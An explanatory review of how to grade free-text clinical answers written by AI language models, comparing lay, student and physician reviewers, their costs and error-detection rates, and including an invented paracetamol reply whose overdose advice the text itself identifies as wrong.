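# Combining non-expert and expert reviewers to grade clinical answers written by AI

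## Free-text clinical answers and the people who grade them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer medical questions in ordinary prose. These free-text clinical answers can't be scored against a fixed list of options, so someone has to judge whether they are right and safe. Physicians are the natural judges, but their time is scarce and expensive, and a model can produce thousands of answers in a day. Evaluators can have lower-paid reviewers, such as students or crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), do much of the reading and ask physicians to read only some of the answers. Whether that is safe depends on what the lower-paid reviewers miss and whether a physician sees the answers they misjudged.

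An invented case shows the difficulty. A woman with flu writes that she takes a cold-and-flu powder at bedtime and asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) she can take for the aches. The model replies: "Adults can take two 500 mg tablets every four hours, day and night, until the fever settles. You can take them with or without food. Rest, drink plenty of fluids, and see a doctor if you feel no better after a week."

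The reply reads well and most of it is sensible, but the dose is wrong. NHS 111 Wales' *Paracetamol for adults*, a public advice page, allows two 500 mg tablets four times in 24 hours, with at least four hours between doses. The reply treats this minimum gap as the regular interval, which gives six doses a day, or 6,000 mg. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts the adult maximum at 4,000 mg in 24 hours and warns that too much can cause liver failure and death. The reply also fails to warn that cold and flu remedies often contain the same drug. The FDA limit covers all medicines combined, so the bedtime powder may push the total even higher. Both faults are serious errors, meaning false statements or omissions that could change care for the worse.

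A multiple-choice examination could easily miss both faults. A model that has to pick the daily maximum from 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 mg may well choose 4,000 and still write the timetable above, since picking a figure and writing advice are different tasks. The answer key is a single letter, so it cannot show that a warning is missing. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that medical models' performance fell by 39.43% when researchers turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. Comparing an answer's wording with a reference answer does not help much either. "One gram, up to four times a day" and "two 500 mg tablets, never more than eight in 24 hours" are both right but have few words in common, while the faulty reply shares many words with the official advice.

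### What a reviewer grades

A free-text answer can be good in one respect and dangerous in another, so evaluators usually grade it on several criteria, which are listed in a rubric. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) uses three criteria: factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation in Rwanda, uses eleven.

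Correctness means that each statement agrees with established medical knowledge. It covers hallucination, which is content that a model has made up or that neither the source nor medical knowledge supports. Judging correctness takes medical knowledge, though a careful lay reader with a good leaflet could catch the error in the tablet dose. Omissions are harder for such a reader to spot, because nothing in the answer points to what is missing. The reviewer must already know that cold remedies often contain paracetamol. Judging possible harm takes still more knowledge, since the reviewer has to estimate what several days at 6,000 mg would do and how likely the patient is to follow the advice.

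Judging clarity takes no medical training, and a member of the public may do it better than a doctor. Relevance is partly a medical judgment. Anyone can see that the reply addresses the woman's question, but Kocaman and colleagues define clinical relevance as usefulness for medical decisions, which takes a clinician to judge.

It matters whether a rubric scores unnecessary content and missing content separately. Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, began with a criterion for each, then merged them into one, "efficiency", on the advice of doctors. The merger makes the form shorter, but an answer now loses marks under the same heading whether it is padded or omits a warning. Rutunda and colleagues kept the two apart, and the general practitioners whose answers they tested scored 4.02 out of 5 for avoiding irrelevant content but only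 3.38 on omissions. A merged score would have hidden their weakness on omissions, which matter more for safety than irrelevant content does.

A single overall grade hides even more, including factual errors in individual sections. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had reviewers rate chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, first as a whole and then section by section. Among answers with three or more sections, most of those rated fully accurate overall had a factual error in at least one section.

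### Kinds of reviewer and what they cost

A non-expert reviewer has no clinical qualification and may be a member of the public, a crowd worker or a student, including a medical student. An expert reviewer is a qualified clinician and may be a nurse, a generalist physician, a specialist or a doctor in training. An automated grader is a language model that grades another model's answers.

At the low end, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) offered survey participants 15.87 US dollars an hour to rate doctors in excerpts from conversations with patients. Cecil and Freedman paid their part-time staff, some of whom were training for medical professions, more than 18 dollars an hour. For later checks, they hired fact-checkers at 30 dollars an hour and general practitioners at 130, both through the online platform Prolific. In *Sense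 and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid US physicians 200 dollars an hour and physicians elsewhere 125.

Many studies pay rates in the middle of the range, and the terms they use for their graders are loose. The annotators of *CQA-Eval* (2025) earned 25 dollars an hour, and those of *MedFabric* (2026), who had biomedical training, earned 50. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), primary care nurses and a doctor received 50 dollars for every ten patient messages they answered, about an hour's work, but this was for writing rather than grading. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) hired five "medical experts" from the freelance site Upwork at 22 to 35 dollars an hour. Each medical claim took them around 20 minutes, so each verdict cost roughly 7 to 12 dollars.

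Physicians can also be much cheaper than this. The licensed physicians in *ProMedical* (2026) received 4 dollars for a comparison that took about half an hour. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, physicians in Bangladesh earned 5 taka per rating, or about 300 taka (a few US dollars) an hour. An entry-level government physician there earns slightly more, 346 taka an hour under the new pay scale. Sharing the grading with non-experts may therefore save very little money in Dhaka, even if it saves a lot in Boston.

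Physician reviewers also differ in how much they know. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) relied on 160 physicians, 47% of whom were first- or second-year residents (doctors in specialist training). Hosseini and colleagues had specialists in radiology and pathology grade answers to consumers' questions. A radiologist grading an answer about flu tablets is in effect a generalist, and may be out of practice.

In the Rwandan evaluation, Rutunda and colleagues asked 101 community health workers, frontline staff with narrow training, to record questions from typical patient encounters. Six nurses screened the 7,143 recordings, at about $0.48 per recording, and rejected 1,534. Local general practitioners, senior nurses and five language models then answered the questions. The researchers drew 524 questions at random and paid six senior doctors with at least three years of clinical experience about $9.17 per question-answer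 pair to grade the answers.

The doctors worked in two groups of three, each with two evaluators and a supervisor. Each evaluator first scored every reply alone, from 1 to 5 on each of the eleven criteria, including the extent of possible harm, its likelihood, and the fit with local conditions. The two evaluators then met to discuss any scores more than one point apart. They could not settle 18 questions, which the researchers dropped, leaving 506. A "pair" seems to mean one question with all its replies, normally five from models and one from a clinician. If so, 9.17 dollars paid for 66 scores, or about 1.50 dollars per reply.

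That is modest pay for a senior doctor, but it is hundreds of times the cost of the model's reply, which was about a third of a cent in English. Rutunda and colleagues calculated the cost of a national service in which each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asks one question every working day. Having doctors check every answer would cost over 13 million dollars a year, even at a tenth of the fee paid in the study.

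### Measuring what a reviewer catches

Four quantities help describe how well reviewers do. Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that a reviewer marks as faulty. Specificity is the share of sound answers that a reviewer marks as sound. Prevalence is the share of all answers that are faulty. Inter-rater agreement is how often different graders give an answer the same grade.

In an invented example, a student grades 1,000 answers, of which 50 are faulty, a prevalence of 5%. The student has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. A flag marks an answer that may contain an error.

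| | Answer is faulty | Answer is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Student flags it | 30 (caught) | 95 (false alarms) |
| Student passes it | 20 (missed) | 855 (rightly passed) |

The student is right about 885 answers in 1,000, an accuracy of 88.5%. A second reviewer who passed every answer unread would be right about all 950 sound answers and wrong about the 50 faulty ones, scoring 95% while catching no faults. Accuracy equals prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity, so when prevalence is low, the second term dominates and accuracy mostly measures how rarely a reviewer raises a false alarm. With the sensitivity above, the student would need a specificity of nearly 97% to match the reviewer who reads nothing.

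Accuracy can mislead in the same way on real data. Gourabathina and colleagues compared language models with physicians on yes-or-no triage decisions, such as whether a patient should see a clinician in person. Always giving the more common answer would have been 83.8% to 85.5% accurate. Llama-3.3-70B was 89.5% accurate on the in-person question, but its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was only 0.686, and always giving the same answer scores 0.5 on that measure.

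Agreement between graders is misleading in the same way. Two reviewers who each flag 5% of answers at random will agree on about 90% of them, nearly always because both passed the answer. Researchers therefore correct for chance, commonly with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Cecil and Freedman's initial reviewers agreed with one another 85% of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was only about 0.15. The ten physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study did better, with an average kappa of 0.612 on whether an answer was correct.

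For scores on a scale, evaluators often use the intraclass correlation, which compares how much scores vary between answers with how much graders differ over the same answer. Kocaman and colleagues distinguish the value for a single grader from the value for the average of several graders. The value for the average is normally higher, so it matters which one a study reports.

Sensitivity is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because someone has to know about the errors that the reviewer missed. Researchers can use planted errors, which are mistakes they put into a text or know to be there, and count who notices them. They can also have someone else read the same text afterwards. Cecil and Freedman did this and found that an individual initial reviewer caught only about 21% of the errors that medical experts later confirmed. The initial reviewers included medical professionals, students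 and AI researchers, and sensitivity was low in all three groups, so lay reviewers alone don't explain the low figure. The figure could also be too high or too low. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and the experts read other reviewers' comments before giving their final judgement, which may have led them to confirm some errors they otherwise would not have.

### A cheap first pass, and the expert's three jobs

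In the basic hybrid design, non-expert reviewers, an automated grader or both grade every answer in an inexpensive first pass. Experts then read some of the answers. In targeted expert review, they read answers that seem likely to be wrong, disputed or dangerous. In a random audit, they read answers chosen at random, including answers that nobody flagged. There is statistical theory on how best to choose the answers experts read.

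If each reading takes five minutes, and students cost 18 dollars an hour and general practitioners 130, having a general practitioner grade all 1,000 answers would cost about 10,800 dollars. If the student in the table reads everything, and a general practitioner reads only the 125 flagged answers and audits 50 of the others, the cost falls to about 3,400 dollars. But the student passed 20 faulty answers. The audit would find about one of them on average, and roughly three times in ten it would find none.

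Within such a design an expert can do three different jobs: write the standard, check a sample, and settle disputes.

Experts who write the grading standard pass medical knowledge to graders who lack it. Hosseini and colleagues asked three doctors which of their draft criteria were unclear, overlapping or unnecessary, and then revised the list. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), four board-certified physicians, working as unpaid collaborators, edited the rubrics before grading with them. For the flu question, a physician could write one line saying that the answer must give the 4,000 mg daily limit and warn about other medicines that contain paracetamol. A student who knows no pharmacology could then spot both faults. The method works only for faults that the physician foresaw, and a model can make others.

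Checking a random sample shows how well the first pass is working. In Rutunda and colleagues' study, supervising linguists re-read a random 10% of each linguist's transcripts and translations. The same routine would suit medical grades. Of the expert's jobs, only a random audit gives a fair estimate of the errors nobody flagged, though finding many errors takes a large sample when they are rare.

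Study designs most readily use a senior person to settle disputes. Philipp and colleagues gave most questions to two physicians and called in a tenth panel member when the pair reached no majority. *ProMedical* used a third senior physician in the same way. But a dispute arises only if somebody notices a problem. Of the 834 passages that Cecil and Freedman sent to their medical experts, 389 were sent only because an automated grader, GPT-5, had flagged an error that the human reviewers had not. In another 35, the researchers had tried to plant an error, but neither the human reviewers nor GPT-5 had flagged one.

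Expert rulings are not conclusive either. In 12% of their initial judgements, Cecil and Freedman's medical experts said they would need to do more research before deciding. When two experts ruled on the same passage, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05. Alpha discounts agreement expected by chance, and it was low partly because nearly every passage in that set was faulty, so two experts who said "error" every time would have agreed perfectly.

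## Experiments on whether lay readers and students notice wrong medical answers

The student in the invented example caught 60% of the faulty answers. In experiments, readers without clinical training sometimes do about that well and sometimes far worse. How well they do seems to depend largely on how plausible the error is.

### The over-trust experiment

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how members of the public judge medical answers. NEJM AI later published the paper as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). The researchers took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. The version they used, text-davinci-2, is older than ChatGPT and far weaker than current models.

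Four general physicians then judged whether all the information in each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high accuracy if nobody chose "no" and at most two chose "maybe". Under this rule, 56% of the answers were high accuracy and 44% were low.

Three "maybe" votes could put an answer in the low-accuracy group even if no physician had found anything false in it, because "maybe" meant that the information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians graded the GPT-3 answers and the doctors' replies without knowing which was which, and rated the two about equally for accuracy. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower, so some of the low-accuracy labels may reflect distrust of AI.

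The researchers chose 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy answers and 30 of the doctors' replies. They recruited readers through Prolific, mostly aged 18 to 49. In the main experiment, 96 readers each saw ten of the 90 responses without learning who had written them. They said whether each response was valid and rated it on several five-point scales. When rating what they would do next, they imagined that they had asked their own doctor the medical question.

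| | High-accuracy GPT-3 | Low-accuracy GPT-3 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would look for more information (1–5) | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Understood the response (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

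If a "not valid" verdict counts as a flag, these readers had a sensitivity of 13% and a specificity of 95%. If 50 of 1,000 answers were faulty, they would flag six or seven of the faulty answers and wrongly flag about 48 of the others.

Readers rated the low-accuracy answers slightly lower for validity, trust and completeness, but none of these differences was statistically significant (p-values between 0.12 and 0.18). With only 30 answers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small real difference. Its evidence on harm is weaker. According to the preprint's abstract, readers were inclined to follow potentially harmful advice, but the physicians had graded how accurate, complete and definite each answer was, not how harmful. Readers' willingness to follow the advice also did not differ significantly between the three kinds of text.

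Two further experiments concerned the source of the answers. In one, 98 readers guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each text and were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance. Their average confidence was around 3.8 to 4.0 out of 5 whether they guessed right or wrong. In the other, 100 different readers saw a randomly assigned label naming the source. High-accuracy GPT-3 answers scored 4.55 for trust when labeled "Doctor" and 4.10 when labeled "AI". The label made no significant difference to trust in the low-accuracy answers. Evaluators would still do well to hide the source from graders, since it affected both lay readers and physicians.

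Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings should carry over to newer models because those models also make things up. That is plausible, but their experiment cannot test it. Newer models make fewer errors, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot.

### A better result with more obvious errors

Lay readers did much better in a later survey. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) recruited 115 people online and showed them 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. The researchers generated the exchanges with Genspark, an AI service that combines several models. Ten exchanges contained accurate advice and five contained inaccurate advice.

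Across all responses, readers disagreed that the advice was accurate in 58% of ratings of wrong advice and 14% of ratings of right advice. These rates are close to the hypothetical student's 60% and 10%. Counting "neutral" ratings as flags too would raise them to 77% and 25%, which would catch more errors but give the expert many more sound answers to read.

Results varied widely around the average. Readers did best, at 77%, on a reply that told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous". Another reply blamed the headache with disturbed vision on eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water. Only 42% of readers disagreed that this reply was accurate, and 36% agreed. The headache reply is more worrying because its advice sounds sensible.

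Weaknesses in the design make the 58% hard to generalise. The researchers decided which advice was wrong, and no clinician checked their decisions. Every participant saw the exchanges in the same order, so they may have become more suspicious as they went along. The researchers did not ask about education or occupation, so some participants may have had medical training.

### What partial medical training adds

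Medical students are cheaper than physicians and know more medicine than the public, which makes them attractive as first-pass graders. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students who had finished their foundational courses but had not begun their main clinical placements. Each answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. One group of 37 saw no explanation, another saw correct AI explanations, and the third saw misleading ones that often used true premises to support a false conclusion. The explanations were similar in length and format, so students could not identify the misleading ones by their style.

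According to Solan's news report *Study* (2026), students without explanations answered 21% of the questions correctly. Students given correct explanations answered 23% correctly, which was not a significant improvement, and those given misleading explanations answered 9% correctly. In the misleading group, 70% of wrong answers were the option that the explanation promoted, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. On the most persuasive items, 82% of students picked the promoted wrong answer.

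Before reading any explanation, these students chose the right option 21% of the time and the wrong option that was later promoted about 20% of the time, close to what they would get by guessing among five options. The trial's results therefore apply mainly to students facing questions beyond their knowledge. Students who know the material may be better at resisting a bad explanation.

Students who simply followed whatever they read should have gained a lot from the correct explanations, so obedience does not explain the results either. In the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) point to evidence that fluent, ready-made answers can leave learners with shallower knowledge. That might explain why the correct explanations helped so little, but not why the misleading ones were so effective. They also stress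 that the students worked without supervision in an artificial test.

Students who saw a correct or misleading explanation were more confident than those who saw none, averaging about 1.9 on a three-point scale compared with 1.42. Students given correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those given misleading explanations showed no such difference. An evaluator who has students do a first pass and flag only the answers they feel unsure about may therefore miss the most convincing errors.

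### Fluency in place of correctness

Readers who cannot judge whether an answer is medically correct can still judge whether it is clear, seems complete and sounds knowledgeable. The most likely explanation for the over-trust results is that readers graded these qualities and mistook them for correctness. Shekar and colleagues' readers said they understood GPT-3's answers better than the doctors' replies, and their ratings put the three kinds of text in the same order for understanding, validity and trust.

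One question from that experiment shows how this can happen. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and that the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 said surgery might improve the condition but was not guaranteed to. To someone who has never heard of the condition, GPT-3's reply sounds careful and the doctor's abrupt.

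The order of ratings is weak evidence for a mechanism, but an experiment on skin lesions tested the mechanism more directly. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave 623 lay people a tutorial and asked them to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. Participants judged each image alone and then with AI help, or in the reverse order. The AI classified ten images correctly and two incorrectly. Some participants saw only the AI's classification and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a much newer model than the one Shekar and colleagues used.

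When the AI was right, the written explanation raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the verdict alone. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and 14.6 without it. The explanation improved overall accuracy because the AI was usually right, but a first pass is meant to catch the AI's errors, and the explanation made those harder to catch.

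Xu and colleagues think that a written explanation persuades because it gives readers a complete account that takes little effort to follow, whereas they must interpret a heat map or compare similar images themselves. An explanation that mentions an irregular border may also lead the reader to see one. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The researchers also gave a harder diagnostic task to 320 medical students and to primary care physicians, and the students deferred to the AI more often. The study has since appeared in Nature Medicine, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Its participants diagnosed photographs rather than grading prose, and the researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound more confident.

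In Denecke and Gabarron's study, however, whether the chatbot's wording was confident or tentative had little influence on readers. Readers rated all five wrong replies as sounding less confident than any of the ten right ones, regardless of wording. On familiar complaints such as heartburn and fever, readers may have judged the content first and let that affect how confident the reply sounded to them. Fluency probably influences readers most when they don't know enough to judge the content themselves.

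### Readers with warnings, training or references

The low detection rates could understate what a properly equipped lay reviewer can do, because most of these participants worked under different conditions from a hired grader. Shekar and colleagues asked people to react as patients would, and Teng and colleagues asked students to pass a test. Nobody paid them to look for errors or gave them a rubric and a search engine.

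Pay and clear instructions alone are probably not enough to make individual reviewers reliable at finding errors. Cecil and Freedman paid their reviewers to grade answers section by section, and individual reviewers still missed most of the errors.

Warnings have a modest effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with a classification task, 93% of participants who had been warned reported noticing errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, about 24% and 21%. Noticing that a system makes errors is also easier than catching each one.

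Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then let them use a chatbot on a diagnostic case. Even after the lecture, accuracy worsened for 26 students, though it improved for 65. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so a student's sense of being influenced did not indicate whether the influence was good. Because every student heard the lecture, the exercise cannot show whether the lecture helped.

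References look more promising, though the evidence comes from outside medicine. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked general factual claims using either retrieved passages or explanations by ChatGPT. When the explanations were wrong, people still relied on them and did worse than with the passages or with no help. Showing explanations both for and against a claim reduced this over-reliance, but was not significantly better than showing the passages alone. Adding explanations to the passages did not help further.

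Participants in *Show me the evidence* (2026), another fact-checking experiment, treated the underlying evidence as their most important consideration. Placing evidence next to the AI's output can get people to engage with sources much more than a link does. For the flu question, this would mean printing the NHS dosing advice beside the model's reply instead of having another model explain whether the reply is right. A lay grader could then compare the two dosing schedules line by line. The missing warning about cold remedies would be harder to catch, because passages chosen to match the reply's dosing advice may not mention other medicines.

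## Experiments on whether clinicians notice errors in AI-written text

A hybrid design relies on physicians to catch what lay reviewers miss in the first pass, such as the absent warning about cold remedies. Physicians have the knowledge to do this, but in most experiments that tested it, clinicians overlooked many errors in AI-written text, and in several they overlooked most of them. The number overlooked depended a good deal on the kind of error and on whether the clinicians had anything to compare the text with.

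### Drafts that physicians were about to send

Many US clinics let patients send written questions through an online portal, and some now have a language model draft the reply for a doctor to edit. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this work in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro's team gave 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft, to 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The researchers checked whether the errors remained in the replies the physicians "sent".

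On average, the 20 physicians left the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four errors. Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to correct each error adequately, epocrates reports. If these physicians had been grading, their sensitivity would have been about 33%, roughly half that of the student in the invented example.

Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. About two thirds of the faulty drafts went out with the error still in them, so in roughly a quarter of cases a physician must have edited the draft but left the error in. An evaluator who counted edits would have mistaken those cases for careful reviews.

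*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used AI drafts little and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Clinicians in practice evidently don't approve every draft as written, but their edits may not show that they notice errors. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so much of the editing may have been cutting, and a physician can shorten a reply without noticing a wrong dose.

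In a survey, 90% of the physicians in Biro's study agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had sent at least one faulty reply. Their opinion had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. Still, these results mean that an expert's general confidence in a model is poor evidence that the expert has caught its errors.

### Automation bias

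Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly. It can cause a clinician to miss an error, but so can haste or lack of knowledge.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan published in NEJM AI in April 2026, tested for automation bias. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. Half were offered the recommendations unaltered, and the other half were offered versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry on MedPath describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant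 ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Three physicians who did not know each participant's group scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% and those given partly corrupted advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. For the leading diagnosis alone, the figures were 90.5% and 76.1%.

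These averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If only those three were affected, accuracy on the leading diagnosis fell by about 29 points in them. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop may have been larger among physicians who read the bad advice.

The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working without AI. Some of the gap may therefore come from the good advice helping, rather than the bad advice doing harm. Teng and colleagues' trial with medical students did include an unaided group, and misleading explanations lowered scores to well below the unaided level, so harm is plausible here too.

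The trial also cannot show what effect the AI literacy training had on automation bias, because every participant was trained. It shows only that 20 hours of training did not eliminate the bias. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes the trial as finding that the training made no difference.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

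That group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Like a first-pass flag, the traffic light drew attention to the cases that most needed checking. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial does not show the effect of each one separately. A green light on a faulty recommendation could make a physician less careful, and an improvement in the average score could hide that.

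### Clinicians asked to judge the text

A grader isn't also answering messages or diagnosing a patient, and knows that the job is to find faults. Two experiments come closer to these conditions, and their results differ widely.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI into clinical education*, tested 137 doctors in general-practice training at four Chinese hospitals. The researchers first had GPT-4o answer 386 questions from a general-practice examination and explain its answers. Senior general practitioners found 87 faulty responses, of which 74 had the wrong answer and 13 had the right answer but a flawed explanation. The trainees then judged a set of responses, half sound and half faulty, as correct, incorrect or uncertain. They worked in group sessions so that nobody could look things up.

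The typical trainee accepted 86% of the sound responses but also 74% of the faulty ones. As a grader looking for faulty answers, such a trainee would have a sensitivity of 26% and a specificity of 86%. The paper uses "hit" for accepting a sound answer, so its 86% hit rate is not the rate at which trainees detected errors. Overall accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Trainees were least accurate on the clinical cases, where GPT-4o also performed worst, with only 44% of its responses found sound after expert checking.

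The researchers excluded five questionnaires "with all correct answers". This makes the published figures slightly too low if those trainees had caught every error, or slightly too high if they had ticked "correct" throughout.

Low sensitivity can come from an inability to tell good answers from bad or from a reluctance to call anything wrong. Zhou and colleagues separated the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. It measures the ability to discriminate with d′, which in the terms used here is

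d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity),

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. A d′ of 0 means guessing. The trainees averaged 0.39, which is poor, and most also leaned towards accepting what they read.

The formula gives a rough estimate of what a firmer instruction could achieve. If a trainee with a d′ of 0.39 were equally ready to accept and reject, sensitivity and specificity would both be about 58%. Telling trainees to be suspicious could more than double the share of errors they catch, but they would then reject 42% of sound answers instead of 14%. To catch more errors without rejecting more sound answers, they would need more knowledge or something to check the answers against.

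Experienced readers of medical notes did better in *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one planted error. Most texts came from medical examination questions, into which annotators inserted a right or wrong answer. The others were real hospital notes. In half of them, medical students replaced a phrase with a similar but wrong one that had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. No language model wrote the underlying cases.

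Two doctors checked 569 of the texts. About half of these presumably contained an error, as in the full test set. The doctors said whether each text contained an error, which sentence it was in and how to correct it. One was right about whether a text contained an error 80% of the time, and the other 72%. They caught between 69% and 83% of errors in diagnosis, management, treatment and choice of drug. One caught 73% of wrongly named germs and the other 43%, but the full test set had only 18 such errors.

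Together, these results give the two doctors a sensitivity of about 81% and 71% and a specificity of about 78% and 72%, so both wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the sound texts. Their d′ was therefore roughly 1.7 and 1.1, much higher than the trainees'. Some of the difference may come from the texts, since an error that contradicts the rest of a note is easier to find than one that needs outside knowledge.

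Doctors who correctly flagged a note as containing an error had not always found the error. On the hospital notes, one doctor was right about whether there was an error 76% of the time, but identified the right sentence, or correctly found no error, only 42% of the time. In about a third of the notes, this doctor correctly reported an error but pointed to the wrong sentence.

For example, one examination-based text describes a 50-year-old woman with heartburn, weakness, pale skin and a fast pulse, whose doctor tests her stool for blood. The expected next step was an endoscopy. One of the two reviewing doctors marked the text correct. The other reported a different error, a lack of follow-up after a cervical biopsy. An evaluator who recorded only "error" or "no error" would have credited the second doctor with finding the error.

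### Invented additions, plausible details and omissions

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a paediatric emergency department that provides the best evidence that the kind of error matters. Researchers randomly assigned children's discharge documents to be assembled from templates or drafted by an open-weight language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of those drafts before signing them.

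The clinicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27%). The same group of clinicians read the same set of documents, so general haste cannot explain the difference. The numbers are small, but the gap is wide enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Raters judged none of the discrepancies in the final physician-facing records to be seriously consequential.

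An unsupported addition is an extra claim about a child the clinician has just treated. If the draft mentions a fever that nobody recorded, the clinician can check it against memory or the chart and delete it. A wrong expansion of an abbreviation replaces the correct text. For instance, "NAD" in an examination note can mean "no abnormality detected" or "no acute distress", and both read naturally. To catch the error, the clinician has to stop at a phrase that looks normal and work out what the original note meant.

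Inventions are much harder to spot without such a record. In a study published in npj Digital Medicine in September 2026, junior clinicians worked through simulated encounters with medical information from GPT-4o. Ashoo reports that they detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations, and that 13% of the clinicians detected none. The participants were less experienced than many expert reviewers. The 15.8% may include plausible mistakes as well as inventions, because researchers define hallucination differently. Zhou and colleagues, for example, use the word for any wrong answer or flawed explanation.

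Still, the most likely reason for the gap between 82% and 16% is that the emergency clinicians knew the patient. Someone grading a free-text clinical answer usually doesn't, like the junior clinicians. The grader has only the patient's question as a record, and can't use it to check whether a drug interaction or guideline in the answer is real.

The junior clinicians also did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, so an evaluator cannot assume that experts who overlook trivial errors will still notice dangerous ones.

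References help with only some of this. Ashoo distinguishes three checks on an AI answer that cites sources: whether the sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, whether the model interpreted them correctly, and whether its conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. A physician can do the first check quickly. The other two may require reading the studies and reconstructing the argument, so a physician can miss a plausible but wrong conclusion even when all the citations are real.

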